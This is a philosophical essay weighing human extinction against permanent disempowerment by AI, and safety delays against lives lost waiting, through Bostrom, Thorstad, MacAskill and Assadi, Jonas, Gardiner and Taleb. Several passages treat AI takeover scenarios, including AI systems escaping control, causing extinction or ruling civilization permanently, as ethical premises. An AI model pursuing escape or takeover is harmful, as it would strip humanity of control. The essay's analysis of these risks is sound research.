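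Frick's answer can appeal to people who hold the *intuition of neutrality*, which says that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. This intuition is hard to state consistently. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child whose life scores 50 for wellbeing, or the same child with a life that scores 60. If each life would leave the world exactly as good as having no child, the two lives must be equally good, but the second is better. A defender can say instead that the worlds with and without the child are not precisely comparable. The philosopher John Broome objects, in an argument Frick discusses, that this kind of neutrality is "greedy" because adding a happy person might cancel out a real harm to someone else, so that the two changes together no longer made the world worse.

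The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that everyone else will die 30 days after their own death. He expects that many of their projects would lose much of their point, such as cancer research that would take decades to produce results. If he is right, present beneficiaries need future ones to exist, even ones they will never meet. But this can't fully explain why survival matters, since it values later generations only for what their existence does for earlier ones.

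Frick's most serious difficulty is saying what has to continue, and how much of it. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns points out that philosophers use the word in many ways without clear agreement. If it means the biological species, a few thousand people on an island would be enough. If it means rational life or culture, AI systems might carry it on without us. Someone who finds that unsatisfying can turn to conservatism, one of the positions Mogensen surveys, which holds that we have a reason to keep an existing thing of value even when we could replace it with something somewhat better.

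### The impersonal answer

On the most familiar impersonal view, extinction is bad because it prevents a huge number of good lives. Counting those lives gives survival far higher priority than the deaths alone would. Their absence matters on this view because it is a loss of value, even though it wrongs no one.

According to Queen's University's summary of his paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, Owen Clifton reports a common objection that we have reason to make people happy, not to make happy people. He adds another objection that bears directly on disempowerment. It compares a utopia of 10 billion people whose lives each score 10 with a dystopia of 100 billion people whose lives each score 2. The dystopia has the higher total, 200 billion against 100 billion, so someone who cares only about the total must prefer it. Yet most people think losing a utopian future would be terrible and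 losing a dystopian one much less so. A steward who cared only about the total could likewise prefer a crowded, disempowered world to a smaller one that governed itself.

An impersonal view can avoid this result by counting freedom and achievement as well as happiness, if it gives them enough weight. It would still have no built-in preference for human beings. Nobody knows whether AI systems could live good lives, but if they could, human extinction caused by them might be a much smaller loss on this view than an asteroid impact that left the planet lifeless.

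### Present people's own stake

The income beneficiaries have a reason to want AI to be safe even if they care nothing for future generations. If an AI system caused human extinction in the next decade, it would kill nearly everyone alive today, so they would lose their lives as well as their income. The analogy with an ordinary trust is misleading here because it makes the safety of the fund look like mainly the grandchildren's concern.

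Let *p* be the amount by which waiting reduces the chance of extinction, *N* the number of people alive today whom extinction would kill, and *L* the number who die because cures arrive later. Waiting saves more of today's people than the delay kills when *p* × *N* is greater than *L*. In the earlier illustration, five years of testing cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, but 40 million people died because of the delay. With 8 billion people at risk, that testing saves an expected 720 million lives. Another 15 years of testing would save an expected 8 million lives, but 50 million people would die because of the delay.

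So the income beneficiaries should want the first five years of testing for their own sake. Their interests conflict with those of the remainder beneficiaries only about the last 15 years. Under the trust model without this correction, all 20 years would count as a sacrifice by present beneficiaries for future ones.

The result depends on when the catastrophe would happen. The first five years remain worthwhile for today's people if more than about 444 million of them would still be alive when it happens. If extinction came in 2150, almost none of them would still be alive, and the case for preventing it would rest on later people. The calculation also treats every death as equally bad, although a cure might give an old patient a few years while extinction could take decades from a child. Models based on life expectancy can correct for that.

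Gradual disempowerment fits the original trust much better than extinction does. People alive today might enjoy the cures and the wealth for the rest of their lives while humans slowly lost control, and later generations would inherit a world they could not direct. Present people's self-interest therefore protects much less against this loss than against sudden extinction.

### Which loss has the stronger claim to precedence

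| View | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Stronger case for precedence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting, including contractualist | Kills everyone then alive, but wrongs nobody who never exists | Leaves survivors who may have a complaint, though a weaker one if they live well | Extinction if it is violent, disempowerment if the alternative is a painless dying out |
| Value of humanity's continuing | Destroys all of this value | Lets humanity continue, perhaps without some of what made it valuable | Extinction |
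| Impersonal | Prevents all future human lives, though AI systems might live good ones | Costs more or less depending on how good the remaining lives are | Extinction, unless disempowered lives would be worse than no lives |
| Freedom as non-domination | Ends freedom by ending everyone who could have it | Takes freedom from every later generation, even under a kind AI | Disempowerment |

A steward who accepts any of these views needs separate estimates of the two risks. The AI Impacts survey can't provide them because it combined both risks in a single question.

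## The argument from the size of the future

A steward who accepts the impersonal view needs to know how many good lives an existential catastrophe would prevent. Bostrom estimated this in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and concluded that reducing existential risk should come before almost everything else. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, quote his advice to utilitarians to make this reduction "priority number one, two, three and four."

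### From haste to safety

Bostrom's paper starts out looking like an argument for speed. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them costs more than ten trillion potential lives. Someone who wanted as many good lives as possible would seem to have every reason to hurry, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

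1. The loss of good lives that people would have lived counts, and a life counts equally whenever someone lives it.
2. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, it could support enormous numbers of good lives for billions of years.
3. Delaying this future costs only the time lost, and our choices can realistically change its date by only years or decades.
4. An existential catastrophe would cost all of this future, or nearly all of it.
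5. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up.
6. So even a very small reduction in existential risk outweighs any realistic delay.

Bostrom later turned this conclusion into a rule called *maxipok*, short for maximizing the probability of an OK outcome. An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

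Non-utilitarians who value knowledge, beauty or freedom as well as happiness can also accept the argument, if they think more of these goods is always better and later ones count about as much as earlier ones. People with a person-affecting view reject premise 1, and Bostrom thought they would have to balance safety against speed.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. To see why, suppose the future would last *T* years, all equally valuable, and humanity has a chance *P* of surviving to have it. Its expected value, counted in years, is *P* × *T*. If a steward waits *d* years and so raises the chance of survival by *Δ*, the expected value becomes (*P* + *Δ*) × (*T* − *d*). The steward breaks even when the two are equal:

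*d* = *T* × *Δ* / (*P* + *Δ*)

Let *T* be a billion years and *Δ* one percentage point, or 0.01. A probability can't exceed 1, so *P* + *Δ* is at most 1, and *d* is at least 0.01 times a billion years, which is 10 million years. It would be longer if survival were less likely, so a steward who raised the chance of survival from 49 to 50 percent could justify waiting 20 million years.

If cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, then a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about one in a billion. This gives safety enormous but finite weight, whereas a steward who gave safety lexical priority would wait a year for any reduction in risk, however small.

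In the earlier illustration, the last 15 years of testing cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. At Bostrom's rate, that tenth of a percentage point is worth about a million years of delay, so both Bostrom's steward and the steward with lexical priority would wait. If those 15 years cut the risk by only one in a billion, the steward with lexical priority would still wait, but Bostrom's would deploy, because a 15-year delay would have to cut the risk by at least 15 in a billion to be justified.

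Nobody can estimate risks from AI to within one in a billion, and researchers' estimates in the AI Impacts survey differ by tens of percentage points. So if a steward has any real evidence that one option is safer than another, the estimated difference in risk will almost always be large enough to outweigh the delay. In practice, the steep rate and lexical priority lead to the same decisions about delay.

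They can differ more visibly over lasting losses. Five years of delay is a tiny fraction of a billion years. But a safety measure that made every later year 1 percent worse would do about as much harm as an extra percentage point of extinction risk, so a steward who balances would reject it if it reduced the risk by less than a percentage point.

The rate also depends on how much the distant future counts. Bostrom said that his conclusion could hold even with some discounting of future goods, but a constant annual discount would change his figure enormously. At 1 percent a year, the whole future is worth about 100 years at the present level, so a percentage point of risk is worth about one year of delay. Many philosophers think it arbitrary to count a life for less just because it comes later. But if humanity faces a constant risk of extinction, later centuries should count for less in expectation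 because humanity is less likely to reach them.

### A future that keeps being dangerous

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, develops this point into an objection. He extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. This *r* is a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

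*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries. If it is 0.1 percent, the future is worth 999.

Suppose a steward cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing the risk in later centuries. If humanity survives this century, it gets the century's value plus a future as good as the one it started with. Together these are worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The steward has raised the chance of survival by *fr*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

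If the steward removes all of this century's risk, *f* is 1 and the gain is *v*, the value of a single century of human life. The gain also doesn't depend on the size of the risk, so halving the risk from 20 to 10 percent is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 to 1 percent. A greater danger gives the steward more to prevent, but it also means that humanity probably won't last long afterward, and these effects cancel out.

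With a hazard rate of 20 percent, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains five years, compared with Bostrom's 10 million. The last 15 years of testing would then add half a year to humanity's expected future, which is 4 billion person-years for a population of 8 billion. If the 50 million people who die because of that delay lose 40 years each, they lose 2 billion person-years. The gain is only twice the loss, compared with about four million times the loss at Bostrom's rate. The steward still waits, but counting the lower incomes over those 15 years might reverse the decision.

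Assuming that every century has the same value is pessimistic, since later centuries may hold more people with better lives, so Thorstad tries more generous assumptions. The table gives the value of cutting the risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

| Assumption | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Every century has the same value | 0.1 | 0.1 |
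| The tenth century is worth 10 times the first, and so on | 0.5 | 50 |
| The tenth century is worth 100 times the first, and so on | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| Values are equal, but the cut lasts forever | about 0.56 | about 56 |

The large numbers appear only where the risk is low. In this model, a severe danger that never ends makes safety work less valuable, which is awkward for people who argue that safety should take priority because the danger is severe.

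Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, challenges a figure that Bostrom published in 2013. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, there will be about 10 million billion future lives. Bostrom inferred that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that the reduction is in the total risk over the whole billion years. Achieving it requires at least a one-in-100-million chance that humanity lasts that long, and therefore a risk of less than two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than many estimates for this century. This seemingly trivial reduction may therefore be far beyond what anyone alive today can achieve.

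He also complains that such calculations often leave out other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated, on the most favorable of their three models, that a $250 billion program against biological catastrophes would cost between about 13 cents and $5 for each year of life it saved. When Thorstad includes other risks, for a total of 20 percent a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities. The same correction applies to a steward of AI, because people who survive AI may still die in a pandemic or nuclear war, and their descendants would then never be born.

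### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations invent technology that could destroy them before they learn to control it, and that those that survive this "time of perils" become much safer. Ord holds a similar view. If they are right, surviving the present danger could secure a very long future.

In the simplest version, the danger ends with this century and the hazard rate then falls to *s*. By the same algebra, surviving the century is worth *v*/*s*, so reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × *v*/*s*.

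| Risk per century after this one | What one percentage point of risk this century is worth |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years |
| 1% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years |

Bostrom's rate thus corresponds to a later risk of about one in 10 million per century. Safety work is also worth less if the dangerous period lasts longer. By Thorstad's figures, if the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 16 centuries of human existence. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, 0.1. The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is close to zero.

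Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reason to expect the risk of extinction to fall as far as the hypothesis requires. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how that would cut the risk so far. For example, if countries united under one government, it would have 20 times as many citizens to protect as a country with 5 percent of the world's people. It might therefore care 20 times as much about extinction, but that is orders of magnitude less than the hypothesis requires.

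Others expect growing wealth or space settlement to reduce the risk. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, a society spends more on safety as it grows richer, because extra consumption matters less to rich people and they have more to lose. Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for a time of perils. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about risks from technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, though each country would rather leave the cost to others. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole.

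Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most to a steward of AI, which is that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. If so, the steward's decision could determine the hazard rate for all later centuries as well as this one. But an entity that powerful and impossible to remove might also be the master that Sparrow warned about, so people could gain near-complete safety by accepting permanent disempowerment.

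Thorstad's objections are good reasons not to be confident in the time of perils hypothesis, but a steward who maximizes expected value doesn't need to be confident in it. If there is a one-in-ten chance that later risk falls to one in 10 million per century, a percentage point of risk now is worth at least a million years, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance makes it worth 10,000 years. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false, which is consistent with either probability. His model shows that premise 2 needs an argument about later risk, but it lowers the rate to a few years only for someone almost certain that the danger will never end.

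### Futures between the best and the worst

MacAskill and Assadi attack maxipok from the other side. They accept that the long-term future matters enormously, but deny that avoiding existential catastrophe is the only important way to improve it. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Write *b* for a baseline in which the decision maker does nothing useful, and *x* for some other action. The gain from the action is

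(*Pₓ* − *P_b*) × *K_b* + *Pₓ* × (*Kₓ* − *K_b*)

The part before the plus sign is the gain from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is the gain from making the surviving future better or worse. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the chance of catastrophe.

In their example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilization by 5 percent at all future times. If the ordinary future is worth 1, the government adds 0.01 by preventing extinction and subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse, but a follower of maxipok would still support it.

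Following Maxipok would avoid such mistakes if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim *Dichotomy* and consider three arguments for it.

One argument that surviving societies would end up with futures of similar value is that any society good enough to survive will eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. One reply is that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments. Another argument is that value has an upper limit low enough for most surviving societies to come close to it. A peaceful, happy world of a hundred billion people seems to have much of the value that any world could have. But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, because a world of suffering gets worse as it grows, so futures could still differ widely in how bad they are.

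The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than most others, so any society that misses it achieves almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but point out that different groups could divide the resources. If a third of the stars went to people who used them in the best way, the future would have about a third of its possible value, which is far from both worthless and the best possible.

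Intermediate futures matter for decisions today only if present choices can affect them for a very long time. MacAskill and Assadi think this is reasonably likely. An AI system enforcing a constitution could copy itself, store backups and check that its goals had not changed, so a set of laws might last indefinitely. Groups that settled distant stars might be able to defend them forever, which would fix the initial division of territory. They think the lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as human extinction.

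In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that maxipok, which Bostrom himself called at best a rule of thumb, should be judged as one, by whether it gives better advice than the alternatives. A single counterexample, such as the world government, doesn't settle that. The same reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most ways of permanently locking in a worse future would leave it less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. Another reader thought that if thousands of groups divided the stars, their successes and failures would average out. Most futures in which humanity survived would then be about equally good, and surviving until the division would matter most.

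A more practical reply was that rival governments might agree not to end the world but are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's short summary of the paper, doubted that even aiming for survival gives clear guidance, because nobody knows whether slowing AI down or pressing on to solve its problems first would reduce the risk more.

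The rule-of-thumb defense seems right about what Bostrom meant, and the difficulty of agreeing on values is a good reason for governments to concentrate on survival. But a rule of thumb can't support lexical priority, because people should set it aside when it clearly gives a bad answer. A steward who could reduce the risk slightly by accepting permanent censorship would have to weigh the reduction against the censorship.

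None of this adds much weight to the interests of people alive today. MacAskill and Assadi want altruists to work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least a tenth of a percent. In a future lasting a billion years, a gain of that size would be worth a million years of delay. A steward persuaded by them would weigh survival against freedom or good institutions in the distant future, but would still give almost no weight to earlier cures compared with either.

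### Tiny chances of vast value

Premise 5 becomes hard to believe when the probabilities are very small. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket with less than a one in 10²¹ chance of giving 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

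Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is *reckless*: for any certain benefit, however good, and any probability, however small, there is some finite prize big enough to make the gamble better.
- It is *timid*: at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for even a slight fall in its probability.
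- It is *non-transitive*: one prospect can be better than another, and that one better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

Bostrom's argument is reckless if value has no upper limit, because a large enough prize then has a high expected value however unlikely it is. Someone who refuses to let one chance in 10²¹ decide anything might prefer a timid view, perhaps one that ignores all probabilities below some threshold. But any outcome can be divided into many slightly different versions, each with a probability below the threshold, so what the view ignores would depend on how the outcome is described. Beckstead and Thomas repair the view so that it ignores only unusually good and unusually bad results, though they think it still has serious problems.

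Putting an upper limit on value avoids the problem of description but has other strange results. If distant galaxies already contained enough happy people to bring the universe close to the limit, ending extreme poverty on Earth would have almost no value. It seems absurd that the importance of helping people here would depend on what happened long ago in places nobody can reach.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson goes further, arguing that tiny chances of vast value should be allowed to decide what we do. He calls this position *fanaticism*, which Beckstead and Thomas say is nearly the same as their recklessness. He defends it largely by arguing that its opponents must either refuse one of the devil's trades, however much he adds to the prize, or give up transitivity, and that their choices can depend on remote events they can't affect. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, grants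 that opposition to fanaticism is very intuitive but argues that the intuitions behind it are untenable.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational, as they have for most of history. This is a reasonable way to refuse the devil's last ticket. However, it gives a steward little help when the probabilities are small but not absurdly small.

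### Whether the objection matters at several percent

If the risk from AI is several percent, a steward can change it by more than a tiny amount. In the illustration, the first five years of testing cut the risk by nine percentage points. Even someone who ignored every chance below one in a thousand would count that reduction in full.

The chance that a vast future follows might still be tiny. Suppose a steward thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that humanity would go on to last a billion years. The first five years of testing then raise the probability of that future by about nine in a million. A timid steward might ignore so small an increase, but the benefits to people alive today are enough to justify that testing.

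The dispute matters more for the last 15 years of testing, which the survival of present people does not justify on its own. If the steward gives a very long future one chance in ten, those years raise its probability by about one in 10,000. People fasten their seat belts against much smaller chances, so ignoring this one would take an unusually strong form of timidity. Even an upper limit on value might not change the decision. If the best possible future were worth only a thousand times as much as the present century, lowering the risk by one percentage point would still be worth up to ten such centuries.

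Ignoring tiny probabilities is more of a problem when many people share responsibility for the risk. If 1,000 separate decisions about AI each added one chance in 10,000 of extinction, someone who ignored chances that small would approve every decision, and the combined risk would be about 9.5 percent. A steward who ignores risks below a threshold therefore has to apply that threshold to the combined risk, not to each decision alone.

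## The argument from precaution, and the reply that delay also kills

Bostrom multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without this calculation, because they think nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, however good the odds. If they are right, a steward can reject the gamble without knowing how long the future might last. Critics reply that waiting is also a gamble, since AI might have saved some of the people who die in the meantime.

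### Jonas's ban on staking humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known case for this view. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he observed that older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbor, concern people who are alive at the same time. Modern technology can affect everyone who will ever live, so he proposed a new rule for public policy: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He admitted that logic alone doesn't require this, since there is no contradiction in sacrificing the existence of later generations for the happiness of people alive today, or in doing the reverse. But Jonas thought humanity must continue, which it does only in the second case.

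Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, turned this into a ban on gambling with humanity. Neither the existence nor the essence of "man as a whole" may become "a stake in the hazards of action," as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*. Jonas used "essence" to mean chiefly the ability to find the truth, judge what is valuable and act freely. His ban therefore covers extinction and at least any permanent disempowerment that would destroy these abilities.

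Jonas added a practical rule that when so much is at stake, people should give more weight to the pessimistic forecast than to the optimistic one. He compared a venture into the unknown to a shot at a target, which has one way to hit and countless ways to miss. People can tolerate many misses in small matters, but none in a matter that could end everything. Evolution makes countless mistakes, but none puts all of life at risk, whereas modern technology advances in a few giant steps that leave little time to correct errors. This explains why people can't rely on trial and error when a single error could end everything, though it doesn't show that disaster is likely, because an archer who aims well usually hits.

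Jonas also thought that technology gains a momentum of its own. He wrote that people are free to take the first step but become slaves at the second, so they need to be careful at the beginning. This describes a race between AI companies fairly well, though people sometimes turn back, as when regulators withdraw a drug that has been on sale for years.

Jonas's deepest reason for precaution is that humanity's ability to judge truth and value is a good entrusted to our care, and our first duty is to preserve it. People in utter misery might reasonably gamble because they have little to lose. People who gamble on technology can't make this argument, since their confidence rests on the abilities they are putting at risk. Jonas concluded that it makes no sense to weigh finite gains against the danger of an infinite loss, which amounts to giving safety lexical priority over those gains.

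He did not object to all risks. He thought that, strictly, people may stake only what belongs to them, but that nobody could live by that rule, because both acting and doing nothing affect others. He therefore let people put some of others' interests at risk, provided they don't do so carelessly or for trivial ends. People have the right to be reckless with their own lives, but humanity's existence doesn't belong to any person or generation. A patient who tries an experimental drug stakes her own life, whereas a steward who deploys a dangerous AI system stakes the lives of billions of people who haven't agreed to it and the existence of later generations who can't.

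Jonas allowed a statesman to stake a nation's existence to escape a terrible evil, not to make a tolerable life better, and he did not extend this permission to staking the existence of humanity as a whole. The distinction between escaping an evil and improving a life counts against a steward who wants AI mainly for faster economic growth. It is less convincing against one who wants to cure fatal diseases, since an early death is an evil and not just a missed improvement.

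Jonas's reason for thinking that humanity must exist is also open to doubt. According to *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a doctoral thesis about him, he argued that living things affirm the value of their existence by keeping themselves alive. He also held that what is good in itself ought to exist, and that whoever has power over it has a duty to preserve it. This argument avoids the non-identity problem because it doesn't require extinction to wrong any particular people. But the thesis objects that nature makes both cruelty and kindness possible, so it can't be our guide to which is right. Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake supports a similar duty without this theory of nature, but that value need not be infinite.

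It is also unclear how much evidence a forecast of catastrophe needs. Jonas asked for serious and sufficiently well-founded possibilities, not mere pessimistic fantasies. Yet Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, reads him as holding that the mere possibility of catastrophe creates an absolute duty. Guillaume contrasts this duty with the legal precautionary principle, which supports provisional measures that governments adjust as they learn more.

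### When the worst case should decide

In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when the worst case should settle a decision. He started from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Nobody could follow this rule all the time, because almost any trip outside could end in death. The political philosopher John Rawls had argued that maximin makes sense only under certain conditions, and Gardiner added a requirement of realism. The rule applies when:

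- the decision maker has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the decision maker cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have worst cases that the decision maker can't accept;
- the threats under consideration are realistic and not merely imaginable.

Advanced AI only partly meets the condition about probabilities. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate the risk, and the middle half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave answers from 1 to 25 percent. But a steward who thinks the risk lies in that range still knows a good deal about it, and would ignore that knowledge by following maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that giving more weight to worse outcomes is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. People may reasonably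 give worse outcomes more weight even when they know the odds exactly, and they can do so without ignoring the better ones.

The condition about gains is more doubtful. It holds for people born in 2150, who will probably have the benefits of AI whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. It may hold for a healthy and prosperous 30-year-old. It fails for someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure within two years, because she will die early if the steward waits. Maximin doesn't favor caution on her behalf either, since her worst case is to die soon whether the steward deploys or waits. A steward who treated the condition as met would be considering the remainder beneficiaries but overlooking some of the income beneficiaries.

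The steward could reduce this conflict by using less powerful AI systems for medical research while holding back any that might escape control. Each cure the safer systems found would leave patients with less to gain from using the riskier ones. But it would be optimistic to assume that the safer systems could find every cure.

Extinction is clearly an unacceptable worst case. But maximin favors waiting only if the worst case under waiting is better than extinction, and humanity could still die out in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic while waiting for safer AI. If those outcomes count, both options have the same worst case, and maximin favors neither.

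The requirement of realism would break the tie only if those other threats were unrealistic. The median AI researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, and Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 over the next century. Both risks are hard to dismiss as fantasy, and a cutoff between those figures would seem arbitrary.

Gardiner's principle therefore works best where the benefits are modest, as with a risky AI system that mainly writes advertisements, and helps less where AI could save many lives. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further. It denies that his principle captures our intuitions about caution and argues that a handful of different practices in navigation capture them better. On that view, a steward might test systems before release and keep the power to switch them off without deriving both precautions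 from one rule.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, offer a mathematical reason for refusing to gamble. A *ruin problem* carries a chance of a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses all his money and can't return to the table. They accept that individuals may make such bets for themselves, but argue that policymakers should never take an action that could ruin the whole world, however small the probability.

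Their central point is that small risks accumulate. If the chance of ruin is *h* each year, the chance of ruin within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 1 percent a year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of ruin in 1 year | In 100 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
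| 1% at first, then halving every year | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. That doesn't follow for a single exposure, since a steward who runs a 1 percent risk only once has a 1 percent chance of causing ruin. They reply that if one such risk is reasonable, another must be too, and that anyone who keeps accepting them will eventually be ruined. This is a good argument against accepting every small risk. But a patient can have one dangerous operation without agreeing to have one every year, and a steward can likewise accept one risk and refuse the next. Even repeated risks need not end in ruin if they shrink fast enough, as the last row of the table shows.

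Resilience recounts an example of Taleb's that explains why humanity can't treat its risks the way a casino does. If one of 100 gamblers goes bust, the others can keep playing, but a single gambler who plans to play for 100 days and goes bust on day 28 can't continue. Humanity is like the single gambler, though the example doesn't show how many days it has to play.

For AI, that depends on whether the risk recurs. If a single transition to advanced AI made humanity safe, the steward would face the risk only once. But if every new generation of AI systems brought new danger, each release would repeat the gamble, and the steward would have to limit the combined risk. The same arithmetic applies to a world without AI. If nuclear war and pandemics together carry an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, a century of waiting carries a risk of 9.5 percent.

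Taleb and colleagues have a separate argument that rules out even one exposure. They measure harm by the amount of destruction and how long it lasts. Permanent destruction is therefore infinitely bad, and even a tiny chance of it outweighs any benefit, because they treat benefits as finite. But a benefit can last as long as a harm. If AI stopped a pandemic that would have ended humanity, the same method would make that benefit infinite too. Humanity would also presumably die out eventually, in which case extinction now would deprive it of a very long but finite future.

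They also used their argument to call for severe limits on genetically modified crops, while accepting small amounts of nuclear power because its accidents stay local. The NESS (2014), a skeptics' blog, called their case mathematically rigorous but too absolute and biologically naive. Its criticism points to a general weakness of the argument, since mathematics can't establish whether a particular technology can cause ruin.

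Their point about uncertainty is more useful. Doubt about a low estimate of risk tends to raise it, because the true risk could be many times higher but can't be less than zero, though people who distrust the models behind a prediction of disaster often feel entitled to relax. Suppose a steward estimates the risk at 1 percent but admits a one-in-ten chance that the analysis is wrong and the true risk is 20 percent. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 1 percent plus 0.1 × 20 percent, or 2.9 percent. Doubt about a high estimate may lower it, so uncertainty gives no reason to add more caution to a figure that is already pessimistic.

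### Danger on both sides

The philosopher Neil Manson found a basic problem with strict precaution in 2002. He considered a *catastrophe principle*, which requires precautions against any activity that might cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward might be infinite. A common reply is that some other god might punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, Manson objected that a precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe, in which case the principle would also forbid it. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay on the debate, points out that this objection defeats the catastrophe principle but not weaker kinds of precaution.

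The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A strict drug regulator protects patients from harmful medicines but also makes them wait for good ones, and some die waiting. Sunstein thinks people often miss this because they pay more attention to the dangers of a new technology than to those they already live with.

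This is a powerful objection to delaying AI, because the death of a patient during the delay is as much a loss as a death in an AI catastrophe would be. About 60 million people die every year. The illustration in which a five-year delay leads to 40 million deaths assumes that AI would have prevented roughly one in every seven or eight deaths over that period. That could easily be too optimistic, but nobody can rule it out. Bostrom has tried to calculate how much delay would be worthwhile for people alive today.

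Going without AI also leaves other existential risks in place. If these risks came to 0.02 percent a year and safe AI would halve them, each year of delay would add about 0.01 percentage points to the total risk.

| Option | Risk from AI | Risk that the delay adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Deploy after 5 years of testing | 1% | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| Deploy after 20 years of testing | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

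A steward who considered only AI would think it safest to wait 20 years. But with the other dangers included, the last 15 years of testing make humanity slightly less safe, and 50 million people die because of those extra years. The figures are invented, and if the other dangers were half as large, waiting 20 years would again be slightly safer than waiting five. So the steward has to estimate the risks from both AI and the other dangers to tell which option is more cautious. Michael Huemer has raised a related problem for strict priority in general.

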